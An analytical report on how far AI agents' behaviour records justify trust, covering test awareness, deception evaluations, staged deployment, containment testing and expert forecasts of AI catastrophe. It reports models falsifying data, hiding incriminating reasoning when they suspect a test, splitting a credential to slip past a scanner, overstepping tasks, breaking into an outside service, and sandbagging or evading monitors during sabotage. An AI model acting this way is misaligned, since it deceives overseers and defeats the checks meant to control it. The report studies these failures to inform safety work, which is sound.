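A model's test record is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. During one experimental training run at OpenAI, signs that a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The company's released models show a similar trend. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

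When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, a rate about 200 times higher. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and when Astra reasoned at greatest length, it showed awareness of being evaluated in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

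OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding every replayed coding task in which either model had voiced suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it removes only tasks where a model wrote its suspicion down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there.

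Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI says Astra may have attacked software in the simulation because it had noticed that nothing was real. However, in some earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their limits. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is therefore still dangerous if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

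Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, test whether a model sabotages safety research when it acts as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. They also test how well the model can tell an evaluation from real use, which helps them judge how much to trust the first result.

More testing lowers the upper bound that the rule of three puts on the failure rate, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a million tests and still misbehave in real use. Records of real use are better evidence about such a model, though failures there harm real people and may go unnoticed for longer.

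### How people extend trust in practice

Some of the best data on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions. By default, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, must approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

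Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when they need to. This is plausible, but few of the interruptions seem to have been about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

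Approval fatigue is a less reassuring explanation for the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. Some users may therefore have switched to automatic approval out of boredom rather than because the agent had earned it. The rise in interruptions, however, suggests that many were still watching the agent.

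Even 750 sessions without a serious failure would only put an upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate per session. That may be good enough for code that a programmer can test and undo, and most of the actions in the study were probably of this kind. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, about half of them in software engineering, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. But people had some involvement in only 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, and Anthropic thinks both figures are probably too high.

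The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth rather than jumping with each new Anthropic model, which the company takes as a sign that growing trust played a part. If so, users probably carried their trust over from one version to the next, which AISI's results suggest is a mistake.

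The study is limited to one company's models, and its findings about experience come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic had Claude classify the data and, for privacy reasons, couldn't read the conversations itself. The figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. People that keen may have been more trusting from the start.

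### Lower stakes and a way back

Supporters of gradual trust-building can accept all this and reply that their approach does not need a clean record to prove an agent safe, because early failures do little damage and people can withdraw the agent's autonomy. They see failures that the record did not predict as the reason to proceed in stages.

OpenAI, for example, first gave its long-running model to a limited number of employees and monitored its use. Besides the GitHub case, the model once split a login credential into two pieces and reassembled it later, which got it past a scanner that blocked credentials. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better on long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards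 caught considerably more misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no further serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, while it was tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The careful stages used in one part of the company had not made tests in another part safer, and those tests ran without the usual monitoring. A company therefore has to apply the stages to every use of a model, including the tests meant to show whether the model is ready for the next stage.

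Some actions also can't be reversed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's post on GitHub, but several contestants had already seen the new training method it described, and the next six record-setting entries all cited it. This did no harm and helped the contest. Withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published the design of a pathogen or an unknown flaw in hospital software.

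In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). This is the clearest case so far of a developer refusing to trust a new version on the strength of its predecessor's record. But the public learns only about models that failed their developer's tests and cannot count the dangerous ones that passed.

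### The pressure to release

A developer loses sales for each extra month it stays at a lower stage if its rivals don't wait. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The usual argument for such a condition, which may well be right, is that a careful company that stops alone leaves less careful ones to set the pace. But the condition removes the commitment to pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to skip stages.

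OpenAI has shown that a company can pause in a close race. In August it held back its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It later stopped training its most capable systems for a time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. But these pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

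Two months is enough time to fix known faults, but not to build a long record. A developer that ran 10,000 test tasks a day for 60 days without a failure would have 600,000 clean tasks, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.0005%. If the model then handled a million tasks a day, that bound would still allow up to five failures daily. By the time the developer has a much longer record, it will probably have replaced the model.

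### Records for catastrophic risks

Five failures a day may be tolerable if each one only spoils a spreadsheet. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, a company might want to keep the chance of one below 1% a year. If it runs a million tasks a day, it would need about 110 billion tasks without a failure to show that the risk is that low, which would take 300 years with the same model.

Makers of self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night.

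Even a large record of agents' behaviour falls far short of justifying more autonomy. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra never received the highest severity rating, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is still about 55 per million tasks. Developers could also count milder failures, which are common enough to measure, and treat a rise in them as a warning. This works only if severe failures tend to follow mild ones, which may not be true of a model that is hiding its aims.

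People can justify confidence in a system without an impossibly long record, as they have with nuclear weapons. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident since 1945, but by the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a yearly chance of almost 4%. The United States set a far stricter standard in 1968, requiring the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Engineers couldn't test enough whole weapons to confirm such low rates. Instead, they fitted components that block the signals needed for an explosion, and others that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. They could then test the components separately and calculate the chance that all the protections would fail together.

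For an agent, the equivalent would be a record of containment. Testers would tell the agent to escape or deceive its monitors, then count how often the barriers stopped it. The result would depend much less on whether the agent was well behaved, although it could still hide its full abilities. OpenAI has run tests of this kind, and the results don't yet support much confidence. When told to, Astra could underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

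Suppose a later agent has completed 10,000 tasks without misbehaving, and its barriers have stopped all 3,000 deliberate attempts to break out. The upper bounds are 0.03% for misbehaving and 0.1% for getting past the barriers. If the two are independent, the bound for both is 0.00003%. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow about 110 escapes a year. But if only 1,000 of those daily tasks involved dangerous access, such as ordering synthetic DNA or controlling part of a power grid, it would allow about one dangerous escape every nine years.

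That would still be too often for a catastrophe. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an agent might misbehave precisely when it found a weak barrier. But with only 1,000 dangerous tasks a day, about ten people could spend five minutes checking each one before it went ahead. The limit on access would also remain when the developer replaced the model, whereas the new model would have to build its record from the start.

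## What experts and forecasters estimate

The record of AI agents' behaviour is too short to show how likely a catastrophe is, so estimates rely on people's judgement. Published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 range from one in ten thousand to about one in five, largely because people were answering different questions.

### The survey of 272 experts

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine said they worked for a company that builds the most advanced models, so commercial hype can't explain much of the result.

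The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 risks from AI, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving that outcome a 20% chance. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards.

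Harm was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. These are the average chances for the four risks closest to the comparison between agents and weapons:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human goals | About 17% | 9% |
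| Multi-agent risks | More than 5% | 5–10% |

The 17% is the 9% score with safeguards plus the eight points by which safeguards lowered it. The range for multi-agent risks follows from the findings that, with safeguards, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above and only five others exceeded 10%.

The "dangerous capabilities" row covers AI systems with skills such as deception, hacking, weapons development and copying themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or a fault. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both of the top two rows. Some of the 21.5% is therefore misuse, and the survey didn't measure how much, so the top two rows can't be read as a tie between autonomous agents and weapons.

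The third row is closer to autonomy risk. Its score is only about four points below the one for weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for the weapons average and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The four-point difference could also simply reflect who answered, since experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Conflicting goals were rated by 125 people, and weapons and cyberattacks by 84.

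The multi-agent row covers conflict, collusion and chains of failures among AI systems. The Hugging Face break-in would fit in that row, but also under conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities, so adding the rows together would count the same danger several times.

In one question, all the experts chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and conflicting goals weren't among the five most common choices. This is modest evidence that AI experts worry more about what people will do with AI than about what agents will do by themselves.

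An average also doesn't show how experts disagree. In their written comments on conflicting goals, some called a disaster unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought the idea implausible because current AI systems have no goals of their own. If half a panel said 33% and the other half said 1%, the average would be 17%, even though no one gave an estimate close to that.

#### A catastrophe without deaths

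A $100 billion loss met the survey's threshold even if nobody died, because the instructions in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. The botnet that Amodei fears would therefore qualify on cost alone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* understandably implied a much higher threshold by reporting the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions".

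The question also asked about harm over five years without requiring a single event, so an expert could reasonably have counted losses of a little over $20 billion a year. This may explain why, with safeguards in place, environmental harm from AI scored 12%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment scored 11%. The experts probably had different kinds of catastrophe in mind for different risks, since it is hard to believe they thought data centres as likely as weapons to kill a million people in five years.

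The survey also doesn't compare agents with nuclear war or pandemics as a whole. Its weapons category covers people *using AI* to develop or use weapons. That is closer to the danger AI adds but doesn't isolate it, because the researchers didn't ask how likely the same harm would be without AI. The category includes autonomous weapons, so an expert might have counted a large war in which armies used AI, even if the war would have happened anyway.

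Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The researchers warn against combining the estimates this way because the outcomes are probably correlated, and they never asked the experts for a combined figure.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is right if the 10% is roughly accurate. The paper describes its figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". An estimate of 20% that was too high by that much should have been 2%.

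The effect of safeguards is perhaps more informative than the estimated risk levels. Experts thought cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from conflicting goals by nearly half, about the same share as for weapons and cyberattacks. This partly supports people who trust oversight, since the experts evidently thought ordinary measures could reduce the risk from misalignment. But the survey didn't specify the safeguards, so one expert may have imagined better monitoring and another a strict licensing law.

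### AI beside nuclear war and engineered pathogens

The best source for a comparison with all nuclear war is an older one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

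These are the median estimates for the period to 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts and superforecasters both ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The experts also ranked it first for catastrophe, but the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' two rankings are consistent if a nuclear war could easily kill hundreds of millions of people but would almost certainly leave survivors, as RAND later concluded.

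The superforecasters' figures are better for ranking the risks, because the same kind of generalist estimated all of them. Each of the experts' figures comes from specialists in that subject, so the 12% for AI and the 8% for nuclear war come from different groups. If one group worries more, its subject will rank higher even if it is no more dangerous. The pathogen figures are weaker in a different way, because participants didn't have to defend them to each other. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey because they feared that discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

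The tournament's questions also covered AI as a whole, without separating agents that act against people's intentions from people who use AI to kill. Its results, like the Delphi survey's, therefore can't be used to estimate the risk from autonomy alone.

Experts and superforecasters differed about every large danger. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that the two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants argued for months and could win money for persuading one another, but their estimates barely converged.

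#### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known individual estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, whereas the tournament's experts thought extinction from AI only about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

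Much of the difference probably comes from what Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. He includes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive, which has no obvious equivalent in nuclear war. His "unaligned AI" category also excludes most misuse, so his figure matches loss of control more closely than either survey's does.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI risk were really 1 in 30 and the nuclear risk 3 in 1,000, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Errors of that size could, however, put engineered pandemics above AI in his ranking.

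In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since the book and that climate risk had fallen. He described some changes that raised the risk from AI and others that lowered it.

### Later estimates

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why people disagree about the risk from AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. After weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and risen from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

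The Institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance on average of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups expected much slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off, which is a reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk a little less. It isn't a reason to adopt the experts' estimates, because predicting how fast AI learns mathematics is different from predicting whether it will kill anyone.

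The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, gives no probability. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They described the likelihood as uncertain and the severity as potentially extreme, which may be accurate rather than evasive. The report had to reflect experts who consider such scenarios implausible and others who consider them likely, and any single figure would have misrepresented most of them.

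Individuals have been less reluctant to give numbers. Carlsmith first used his six steps to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. In 2026, Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the risk at over 10% within a decade. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 covers a century. Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year and Ord's about 0.1%, a tenfold difference even if they had the same outcome in mind.

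### Why the numbers are so far apart

Some of the largest gaps between estimates come from differences in the outcome being forecast. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, covers nearly the same years and is about 60 times higher. Someone could accept both estimates, because a catastrophe had to kill roughly 800 million people to count in the tournament, while the Delphi panel included events that killed a million people or only caused large financial losses.

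Estimates also depend on the period they cover. In the 2023 discussions, the sceptics gave 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, lower than the worried group's estimate by a factor of more than 150. But the two groups nearly agreed about the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% for very bad outcomes from AI in that period, a category that included large falls in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such outcomes and whether people would have time to adapt.

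Small changes in wording can also produce logically inconsistent estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues gave different participants different versions of a question. One version asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A survey comparing AI with nuclear war may similarly rank one threat higher if it describes that threat more vividly.

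The estimates also depend on who answers. The Delphi researchers could track 826 of the people they invited, and only 20% of those completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who think AI risk is overblown have less reason to spend hours rating 24 kinds of it, or to build a career in the field. The researchers acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than experts in general. Superforecasters have the opposite problem, because they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is usually right.

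None of these groups had a base rate for catastrophes caused by AI agents, so every estimate depends on an argument about systems that don't exist yet, often a chain of assumptions like Carlsmith's.

#### Estimates from before the incidents

Nearly all these figures also predate the events of summer 2026. The Delphi panel finished eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One Delphi participant doubted that AI tools could "create their own goals yet" and expected any such system to stay in private testing. That person might answer differently now, although the agents involved in the break-in were also in private testing.

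The incidents are unlikely to bring the two camps together. If the break-in was twice as likely to happen in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in any other, someone who put the risk at 20% should move to about 33%, and someone who put it at 0.12% should move to 0.24%. Even though both drew the same inference from the break-in, their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 100.

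People may disagree about whether the break-in should raise or lower risk estimates. It showed that agents will attack outsiders to get a better score, which should raise them. But it killed nobody and led companies to pause and strengthen their controls, which someone could take as a reason to lower them. Repeating the Delphi survey with the same questions and the same people would show whether their estimates rose or fell, which would be valuable even if the absolute numbers are unreliable.

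### What these estimates can support

A group's ranking of the threats is more reliable than its percentages, because an error that affects every threat equally doesn't change the order. If a superforecaster underestimates every disaster by half, nuclear war still ranks above AI. But a forecaster who was too slow to see AI improving has probably made an error about AI in particular, which could change the ranking.

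The superforecasters' medians also allow a ranking by expected harm. Take a world population of 8 billion and assume that every catastrophe short of extinction kills only the minimum of 800 million people. Subtracting the chance of extinction from the chance of catastrophe gives:

- AI: (1.75% × 800 million) + (0.38% × 8 billion) ≈ 44 million expected deaths
- Nuclear war: (3.93% × 800 million) + (0.074% × 8 billion) ≈ 37 million expected deaths

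The superforecasters' estimates imply slightly more expected deaths from AI than from nuclear war. They thought an AI catastrophe only about half as likely as a nuclear one, but they gave AI a higher chance of killing everyone. This calculation assumes that a catastrophe people survive kills 800 million, which is the minimum. If such catastrophes kill more than about 1.1 billion on average, nuclear war has the higher expected toll. In the famine model, a war between India and Pakistan alone kills over 2 billion. With the experts' medians, AI has the higher expected toll however many people such catastrophes kill, provided the number is the same for both threats.

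The calculation is rough because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. It also covers AI as a whole, not just autonomous agents. None of these surveys asked a single panel about deaths from all nuclear wars, engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, and from agents acting against their developers' intentions, with the same threshold and period for each, which is what ranking autonomous agents would require.
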